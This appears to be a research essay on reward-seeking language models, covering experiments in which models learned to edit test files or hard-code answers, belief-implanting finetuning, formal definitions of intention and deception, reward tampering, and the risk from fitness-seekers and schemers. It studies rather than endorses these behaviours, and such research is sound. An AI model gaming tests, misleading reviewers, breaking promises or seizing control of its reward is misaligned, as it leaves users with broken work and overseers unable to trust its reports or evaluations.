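Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks scored by unit tests. Both models learned to cheat by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues gave these reward hackers and the original models the same documents as before. The table shows the average gap in the grader's favour when the models chose between comprehensions and loops in short Python problems.

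| Model | Original | Reward hacker |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents contain nothing about editing tests. Learning only to edit tests would not explain why gpt-oss-120b became more responsive to whether the grader favors comprehensions. The increase from 33 to 86 points therefore suggests that it learned something more general about satisfying graders.

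Kimi K2.5 also learned to hack, but its gap remained small, a difference that could not be inferred from the fact that both models cheated on unit tests. Even the original gpt-oss-120b, which had none of Redwood's training, had a larger gap than the Kimi hacker. After the document training, the researchers gave both hackers a task that included an impossible test. The Kimi hacker edited the test file in 13 per cent of attempts and the gpt-oss hacker in 2 per cent, though the gpt-oss hacker often passed the impossible test by writing a special case into its program. How often a model tampers with tests is evidently a poor guide to how much its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

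Before these gaps were compared, Redwood's researchers already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b absorbed the training more deeply than Kimi K2.5 and reasoned more openly about reward. The measurements fit that impression, but the small gap for Kimi K2.5 could have another cause. The documents describe a grader at OpenAI, which didn't make Kimi K2.5. A model might work hard to satisfy whatever grades it and still ignore the preferences of another company's grader. So the result shows that a model can hack without having a large gap, but it doesn't show that Kimi K2.5 hacks out of habit.

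### How the method compares with the causal test

The causal test that Kenton and colleagues propose works only if the system has learned that its actions now have different effects. Contrastive finetuning can teach it this without rewarding the behaviour being measured. When Beigi and colleagues changed their tests during training, the new reward itself reinforced whichever submissions scored well. In contrastive finetuning, the model learns only to predict documents, and it gets no reward for writing programs with the quotation marks that the grader scores higher. If it starts writing such programs, the most likely reason is that its existing dispositions are responding to the new belief. The experiment therefore provides evidence about the policy as well as the process that trained it.

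However, the experiment changes the model's belief about the grader, not the grader itself. A new scoring rule can affect a frozen model's decision rule only if information about it reaches the model, and the experiment skips this step by changing the belief directly. A model with a very large gap might keep satisfying an old grader for months because nothing in its prompts revealed the replacement.

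The method also changes two things at once. Suppose that switching the grader's preference to f raises the log-odds of f by g, and that switching the opposing authority's preference to f raises them by d. If the effects simply add up, the measured gap is

Δ = g − d

A gap of zero could therefore mean that the model ignores both authorities or follows both equally. A positive gap does show that the grader matters, unless the model is defying the other authority. To measure g alone, the researchers could train two more copies on documents in which the authorities agree. The difference between those copies would be g + d, and averaging it with Δ would give g.

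Finetuning also alters the model, so the experiment compares two new models to draw a conclusion about a third, the original. The researchers found that this matters in at least one respect. On workplace tasks, the models trained to please a known authority sided with it about 70 per cent of the time before finetuning on the documents and 37 to 46 per cent of the time afterwards, though they still favoured it over the others. The researchers didn't compare the original and finetuned models on a broad range of unrelated prompts.

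The documents also may not create real beliefs. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The model defended this view even when challenged. They then trained it to hack coding tests, which can make models misbehave more widely. A prompt saying that hacking is acceptable prevents this, so the implanted belief should have prevented it too. Instead, the model became more misaligned (scores of 0.37 to 0.55 over several runs) than models trained to hack without having read the documents (0.25 to 0.36). When the documents linked hacking to particular ethical views previously unconnected with it, the models trained to hack did adopt those views.

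Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can add a new association but struggle to override an old one. This matters less for the experiments on coding style, because models are unlikely to have strong beliefs about which quotation marks OpenAI's leadership prefers. It matters more for the honesty test, where one copy had to believe that the leadership values finished tasks above honesty. If the documents didn't instil that belief, that copy, which broke its promise only 9 per cent of the time, may have thought that both authorities wanted honesty. The difference between 87 and 9 per cent would still show that beliefs about the grader matter, but the 9 per cent figure would not show that the copy followed the grader over the leadership.

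The method would also fail if models noticed that their beliefs were false. The researchers used language models to scan about 80,000 responses for signs of suspicion, then checked the flagged cases by hand. They found one in which a model wondered whether the information about graders was a red herring. This result is reassuring about these models, although the scan could only catch doubts that a model wrote down. Developers could probably train even current models to recognise implanted facts.

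When the method finds no gap in an unfamiliar model, the researchers can't easily tell whether the model is indifferent to its grader or the documents didn't work. Getting reliable results took many revisions of the documents and training settings. Recall was also weaker in complicated tasks, and most of the measurements come from short programming problems. Reward-seeking would be harder to detect in a long software project, where it might do more harm.

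### Testing for a terminal edge

Even a perfect measurement of the gap would not show whether a model values its grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up from the same research project, gives one reason to separate the two. The strongest argument that reward-seeking makes a model harder to correct during training applies to a model that pleases its overseers now to achieve something else later. Models may already think this way. According to the title of an October 2026 paper from Apollo Research, the language model GLM-5.3 sometimes considers how its actions in training will shape its future behaviour.

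In the causal framework, the scoring rule's influence on the decision rule is a terminal edge if it remains when the score has no further effects and disappears when the submission has no effects. Contrastive finetuning tests neither condition, but it could test both if each copy of the model read documents about what determines its score and what the score is used for, as well as which style the grader prefers.

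The table gives the grader gap that the definition predicts for each kind of model. These are not experimental results. "Influence" is K in the coding example, which the model keeps if it escapes retraining. The last column covers a model that has learned to copy the grader's taste, whether or not this affects its score.

| What the model believes | Values the score | Values its influence | Copies the grader's taste |
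|---|---|---|---|
| High scores protect it from retraining | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| A lottery decides which models are retrained | Positive | None | Positive |
| Low scores protect it from retraining | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| The grader has a favourite style but gives marks at random | None | None | Positive |

The published experiments resemble the first row, where all three models look alike, except that the documents don't mention retraining. The lottery over retraining separates a model that values its score from one that wants to keep its influence, as the coin toss did in the coding example. Random marks separate both of them from the model that copies the grader's taste, which isn't acting for the sake of its score. A real model might have mixed motives. The size of the gap under the lottery, relative to the first row, would then roughly measure how much it values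 the score itself.

This would take many more training runs. The pairings that involve the grader already require 18 finetuned copies of each checkpoint, and four sets of beliefs would require 72. The model would also have to combine two implanted beliefs while solving a problem, when current models often fail to mention even one. The new beliefs would also be difficult to implant, because models have been trained on a great deal of text about how scores shape training. The idea that a lottery decides retraining would have to override that existing association, and Jose and Stastny found that documents do this poorly.

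If the gap disappeared under the lottery, the model might care only about its influence, or the extra documents might just have distracted it. To find out which, researchers would first need to run the test on models trained to have each motive. They could train these in much the same way as the models that please a known authority, making one model value its score for its own sake and another seek high scores only to avoid retraining.

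It may be impossible to convince a model that its score has no further effects. Outsiders, or developers themselves, could promise to reward a model retroactively for what it does today, and an essay from Redwood Research considers it worryingly likely that reward-seekers would respond. A model that took such promises seriously might think that any recorded score could matter eventually, even if a lottery decided its immediate future. "Score" may also be too broad a label for what the model wants. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes systems that typically behave like reward-seekers but aim for the return on a single action instead of the reward for a whole episode. To distinguish these aims, the graph would need a separate variable for each, and the documents would have to describe a grader that rewards one at the expense of the other.

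## What depends on calling the policy an agent

A user who receives a broken program that passed its checks is equally badly off whether the model was pursuing a high score or repeating a habit. But the difference affects whether the model deceived anyone, what it has an incentive to tamper with, how it will react when somebody fixes the flaw in the checks, and how likely it is to be hiding longer-term plans.

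### What it means to intend an outcome

Machine learning researchers often avoid saying that a model "tried" to do something, because they have no agreed definition of what this would mean. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives a definition of intention that can be tested by experiment. An agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome from some other action would make that other action just as good for the agent.

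In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knew it would burn, because he would still have wanted the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

Let π be the agent's policy, π̂ an alternative policy and U the agent's utility. In the simplest case, the agent intentionally causes an outcome O if

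E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with O fixed as π would have caused it]

and if fixing anything less would not have been enough. That last requirement excludes side effects. The full definition allows O to be one of several outcomes that are only jointly sufficient, because someone may give to charity for three reasons, none of which would be enough alone. It also fixes outcomes only in the circumstances where the agent made a difference. A video recommender that wants viewing time doesn't intend the hours it gets from a user who fell asleep with the app running. Means count as well as ends. A robot sent for coffee intends to get the beans and to avoid being switched off, since it would skip either step if it could have the coffee without it.

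Suppose a human reviewer's approval determines a coding model's score. The model can submit an honest, unfinished program, which the reviewer approves 30 per cent of the time. Or it can submit a program that works only on the reviewer's examples, with a summary claiming that it works in general, which the reviewer approves 90 per cent of the time. The honest program would score equally well if it were guaranteed approval whenever the misleading one would have got it, so a model that values its score intends the approval. It doesn't intend to leave the user with a broken program, because guaranteeing that outcome would not raise the honest program's score.

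### Deceiving a reviewer

Francis Rhys Ward and three co-authors defined deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition, an agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if three conditions hold:

- S intentionally causes T's decision.
- T has a false belief about φ.
- S does not believe φ.

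The definition of belief also refers only to behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and chooses whether to defend or retreat. It gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for the action that suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. Its opponent sees only the action and wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. In equilibrium the signaller always defends, and the opponent attacks only if it sees a retreat. The signaller then averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 points, compared with 2.8 if it retreated when weak. But if the opponent were guaranteed not to attack, the signaller would average 3 by retreating when weak, so it intends to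 prevent an attack. Whenever the signaller is weak, the opponent falsely believes that it is strong. The signaller doesn't share this belief, because it would defend whatever it observed.

The coding model that values its score deceives its reviewer in the same way. The reviewer approves the program as though it worked and would have rejected it after seeing it fail. The model intends the approval and doesn't believe that the program works. If the model had believed that it worked, and would have reported any bug it noticed, it would have been mistaken but not deceptive. On this definition, a reviewer who approves everything unread has no belief about the program, so the model can't deceive that reviewer about it.

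A model that writes reassuring summaries out of habit also leaves the reviewer with a false belief. It meets the third condition too, since it would write the same summary whether or not the program worked. That condition requires only that the model not believe φ, so a model can meet it without ever considering whether φ is true. The model fails only the first condition, because the habit would continue even if approval were certain without it, so it misleads the reviewer without deceiving them.

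The training process counts as an agent that pursues the score. If the reviewer's approvals supply the reward, it will favour misleading summaries because they win approval. Applied literally, the definition then implies that the training process deceives the reviewer, even when the habit it produces does not. This is an odd description of an update rule, but it correctly identifies the approvals as the source of the problem.

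### Fooling a test suite

A test suite is a script that compares outputs with expected values. It wouldn't change its rule if its verdicts had different effects, so it isn't an agent and has no beliefs in the required sense. Even if belief didn't require agency, the script wouldn't believe that the program solves the task, so the coding model couldn't deceive it about that. If someone added a note saying that the program was wrong, the script would still report a pass, because it has no step that uses such a note. A language model used as a grader is a less clear case. It would probably fail a program that it could identify as wrong, but whether it is an agent depends on how one treats its prompt, as it does for the coding model.

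People usually read the test results, however, and developers who see a pass may falsely believe that the program works. Whether the model has deceived them depends on what it values. If it values only its score, their decision to keep using the model comes too late to matter to it and is a side effect. If it wants to keep its influence, that decision is the means to that end, so the model intends it.

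The verdicts below come from applying the definitions and are not published results.

| Model | What checks the program | Who is misled | Is it deception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values its score | Human reviewer | Reviewer | Yes |
| Writes reassuring summaries out of habit | Human reviewer | Reviewer | No, it doesn't intend the approval |
| Sincerely thinks its program works | Human reviewer | Reviewer | No, it believes its own claim |
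| Values its score | Test suite | Developers who read the result | No, their decision is a side effect |
| Values its influence | Test suite | Developers who read the result | Yes |

The last two models could submit exactly the same exploit and leave their developers equally misinformed. This is a weak reason to reject the definition, which was designed to capture intended deception. A developer who cares only about being misinformed can look at the false belief and ignore the intention.

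In all of these cases, the proposition is about the program. A model can deceive a reviewer about a program without concealing what it wants, and some o3 checkpoints wrote openly about satisfying graders. To deceive people about its goals, a model would have to intend a decision that depends on their beliefs about those goals. A model that values only its current score has a reason to do this only when being open would lower that score, while a model that wants to stay in use has a reason whenever being open might get it retrained.

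### Inferring intention from behaviour

The definition of intention refers to the agent's utility and its beliefs about the world, which nobody can read directly from a trained network. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second version that requires neither. It applies to a system that may adopt a new policy when someone changes its environment. Such a system behaviourally intends an outcome if its policy changes when that outcome is fixed in advance. They prove that the two versions agree if the system always adopts the best policy for its circumstances and leaves the alternative policy only for one that is strictly better.

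Researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4 for intention by changing its prompts. When a user wrote that they might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call the emergency services. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition of intention, GPT-4 had intended the user to get help. The test treats prompts as part of the mechanism, which is the choice that allows a model with frozen weights to be an agent.

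The method can go wrong when telling a model that an outcome is already fixed also changes what the model believes or values. In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named the explosive, or that the extra sentence may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

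The same problem would affect a test of the coding model. An experimenter could tell the model that the reviewer will approve any submission, then see whether the misleading summaries stop. They should stop if the model misleads only to get approval, and continue if misleading is a habit. But the model might instead stop because the promise of automatic approval sounds like a test of honesty.

### An objection to putting intentions in the graph

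Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, argue that researchers shouldn't treat intentions as causal variables. They discuss a house where the weather and a heater both affect the room's temperature, and someone turns the heater on when the room would otherwise be cold. Representing this person's intention as a variable would require an arrow from temperature to intention and another from intention to the heater. The heater already affects the temperature, so the graph now contains a loop, and an effect seems to cause its own cause. The graph also treats the person as another mechanism and no longer shows how the house would behave if nobody intervened. Compagno and Zennaro extend this criticism to models with special decision and utility variables, and cite Ward and colleagues as an example.

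Their alternative uses two copies of the causal model. One describes what would have happened without the agent, and the other describes what actually happened. The heater's setting in the actual copy depends on the temperature in the copy without the agent. An intention is therefore a relation between the two copies, and neither needs a loop. The agent doesn't have to act optimally, but in the basic version it has to know the system's causal structure and act before background conditions change.

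The complaint about loops doesn't seem to apply to Ward and colleagues, whose graphs have no loops by definition. They identify an intention by comparing policies when an outcome is fixed, without drawing an arrow from the outcome back to the decision. The complaint about reducing the agent to a mechanism is stronger, because someone who labels a variable as a decision has already assumed an agent. Kenton and colleagues avoid this by starting without labels, though they represent the decision rule as a variable.

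Changing the formalism would resolve little about the coding model. In the two-copy model, an unexplained correlation between the weather and the heater can reveal an agent. A similar correlation between difficult problems and hacked tests might mean that the coding model intervenes when honest work would fail, but a habit of skipping whatever looks hard would produce it too. Compagno and Zennaro also propose identifying a goal by intervening on an action's effects, which is much the same experiment as changing the scoring rule. For example, to find out whether people smoke for pleasure or for tar deposits, one would change each effect and see which change alters their smoking.

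### An incentive to control the grader

One can ask what a high score would give a system reason to control before knowing whether the system is an agent. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, answer this from a graph that marks one decision and the utility it is supposed to maximise. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if controlling X is a way for it to affect its utility. More exactly, let U(X_d) be the utility when X takes the value it would have had under decision d, while everything else follows from the agent's actual decision. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, some d gives

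E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

in the situation the agent observes. One can picture the agent making its decision twice, with one copy acting only through X and the other acting through everything else. If the first copy makes a difference to utility, the agent has an incentive to control X. An earlier definition included anything the agent would benefit from manipulating, even if it had no way to do so, a fault that *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) corrects.

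Suppose the coding model can edit the test file, F, before the grader runs it. Its best submission edits the file and scores 1. Suppose also that the same program would score 0.2 if the grader ran the unedited file. The difference shows an incentive to control F. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph allows such an incentive only if it has a path from the decision through the variable to the utility. The coding example has a path from D through F to G, but none from D through C to G, so the score creates no incentive to control correctness, even though the developers want correct programs.

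*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes changing the reward function, falsifying the information it receives, and exploiting a reward function that was badly specified from the start. It calls only the first two "tampering". By this standard, using a configuration file to change how the tests run is tampering, while writing a program that exploits an incomplete set of tests is gaming.

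In their grid world, a robot is meant to collect diamonds, but its initial reward function favours rocks. A user will correct the function if the robot visits them, and the robot can also change the function on its own. A robot that maximises whatever reward it receives changes the function to reward both objects, then collects both. A proposed remedy has the robot judge future outcomes by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by switching to a more generous one. But if the robot takes into account how corrections would change its later actions, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though its reward function would never change, it accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

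None of this shows that a trained policy wants to control its grader. The incentive is defined for optimal policies, and the modeller chooses the utility, usually by copying the training objective. The tampering paper states that it covers only the training objective, not goals that a learned model might have. It also warns that a graph can rule out an instrumental goal but can't prove that one exists, since an arrow means only that an influence is possible. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, similarly notes that we can measure how much an observation is worth to a man watering his lawn only if he would adapt his watering when he lost that observation.

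The analysis therefore describes the training process first. Even if the coding model works by habit, an attempt that happens to edit the test file will score well, and training will make such edits more common. Developers should therefore prevent the model from editing the file, whatever they believe about its goals. Once training stops, the incentive is a guide to new behaviour only if the policy itself adapts to raise the score. A habitual model might never edit a test file it has access to, or might keep editing one that no longer affects the score.

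Ward and colleagues prove that intention requires the same kind of path as a control incentive. If a reviewer's decision doesn't affect the model's utility, the model can't intend that decision and so can't deceive the reviewer by causing it. Sahbane and colleagues tried to prevent deception by cutting this path during training. In the war game, the signaller learned to be honest. In a second game, the signaller's points depended entirely on its partner's guess of a number. It usually earned points by helping the partner guess correctly, but in a tenth of rounds it could earn more by misleading the partner. Cutting the path left the signaller with nothing to learn from. The same would happen to a coding model trained only on a reviewer's approval.

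They also tried replacing any policy that met the definition of deception with the best honest policy found so far, which led to the best honest policy in both games. However, their program had to check every possible situation, which is practical in a game with only a few but much harder for a model that writes software.

### What happens after the flaw is fixed

The clearest practical difference between a habit and pursuit of a score should appear after developers repair the grader. A habit of returning an object that compares equal to everything stops earning reward once the tests reject them. A reward-seeker that learns of the repair should look for another flaw and do the work honestly if it finds none. Developers can therefore make progress against a model that only has habits by listing its tricks and blocking them one at a time, but a model that seeks reward may respond to each repair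 by finding another exploit.

But the test has to take place after the weights are frozen, because further training would make even a collection of habits shift to whichever flaw still earned reward. Beigi and colleagues closed some flaws during training, so their model's move to the remaining one could have happened this way. A better test would replace the old flaw with an unfamiliar one and give the model some way to discover it, such as access to the grading script. A habitual model would keep using its old trick even though it no longer earned a score, while a reward-seeker would switch to the new flaw.

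Real results could be harder to interpret. A reward-seeker that failed to notice the new flaw would start writing honest programs, and developers might conclude that it had stopped seeking reward. A model with many habits might have one that happened to exploit the new flaw. Varying the flaws would reduce both problems, since a capable reward-seeker should find at least some of them, and a model's habits should not keep working by chance on unfamiliar graders.

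In November 2026, Redwood Research reported that models including GPT-5.6 Sol appear to hack because doing so increases their score. If that is right, repairing individual exploits will not be enough for these models. However, developers can redirect the pursuit of a score more readily than a habit. The late o3 checkpoint almost stopped breaking its promise once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. There is no reason to expect a habit of lying to change with that belief. But this control is only as good as the grader, and it works only while the model believes that it is being graded.

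### Pursuing a score without long-term goals

The most worrying interpretation of a model that games its grader is that it is deceptively aligned, or scheming, which means it behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later. A policy that meets the causal definition of an agent isn't necessarily a schemer, because an agent's goal can be something that happens within the next few minutes.

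Alex Mallen of Redwood Research separates the possibilities using the behavioral selection model's graph, which runs from actions through reward to influence in deployment, and then to whatever that influence brings about. Mallen calls a model a fitness-seeker if it aims at influence in deployment or at something shortly before it on the graph, such as reward, and a schemer if it aims at something after that influence. In the coding example, a model that values G or K for its own sake is a fitness-seeker, while a model that wants K in order to bring about some later result is a schemer. Rote tricks, such as hard-coding the answer to a faulty test, come earlier on the graph. Mallen treats them as a separate and probably less dangerous problem, because they involve less ambition and may fail in unfamiliar circumstances.

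We can't tell these models apart by their high reward, but Mallen suggests that a schemer has to do some extra reasoning. It has to remember that it seeks reward only to serve a later goal, and that it should stop if seeking reward no longer serves that goal. The model never uses the second part in training, so it might lose that part and simply seek reward. This argument about simplicity is plausible, but no experiment has yet measured such a loss, and Mallen considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will emerge at all.

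A reward-seeker in the usual sense cares about reward in the current episode. Mallen defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, so it need not match one conversation. If developers separately reward a model for admitting that it cheated, the admission and the cheating belong to different episodes. The model doesn't care about anything that happens after the reward, including whether training changes it. One reason to expect this limit is that training would remove any concern for reward in other episodes (Redwood Research, 2026). If a model gave up 0.1 of its current score so that another episode could gain 0.5, training would reinforce that choice less than keeping the 0.1.

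This makes such a model easier to catch than a schemer. In Mallen's "honest test", developers truthfully offer a model full control of its own weights and training process inside an isolated container. As with the offer of high reward for a harmful act, a reward-seeker should accept and a model that values influence should decline. The reward-seeker should then set its reward to the maximum. It might also report another copy of itself for misbehaving, because it gains nothing from that copy's success. All of this depends on the reward-seeker believing the developers, and Mallen thinks it may well not believe them.

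Even so, a reward-seeker undermines evaluations without a long-term plan. If it works out what behaviour a safety test rewards, it will produce that behaviour, and the result will show how well it understood the test. It could behave quite differently when it expects no grader, or a different one. If the evaluator's approval is the score, the model may also meet all three conditions for deception while caring about nothing beyond the end of the test. Evidence that a model has no long-term goals therefore doesn't show that its test results are reliable.

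Training against signs of reward-seeking may make the problem worse. It might produce a model that no longer seeks reward, or one that has learned not to believe honest tests. It might also select for a model that seeks influence by whatever means keep it in use. Mallen describes developers in a race as having to choose between deploying a visibly misaligned model, training harder against the warning signs, and losing. Competition could push them to train harder, which risks producing a model whose misalignment is harder to detect.

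The length of an episode also matters. A model that expects its reward after writing one program has little time to do anything drastic. But if a model regards months of deployment as a single episode, its best way to score well could be to seize control of whatever determines its reward. A model with mixed motives, which mostly wants reward but cares slightly about the distant future, could also sabotage later systems whenever doing so would barely reduce its reward. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* regards fitness-seekers as notably safer than classic schemers, because separate copies generally don't share a goal and it would take relatively little to satisfy many of them. But it still expects them to pose a risk of some of the same catastrophic outcomes.
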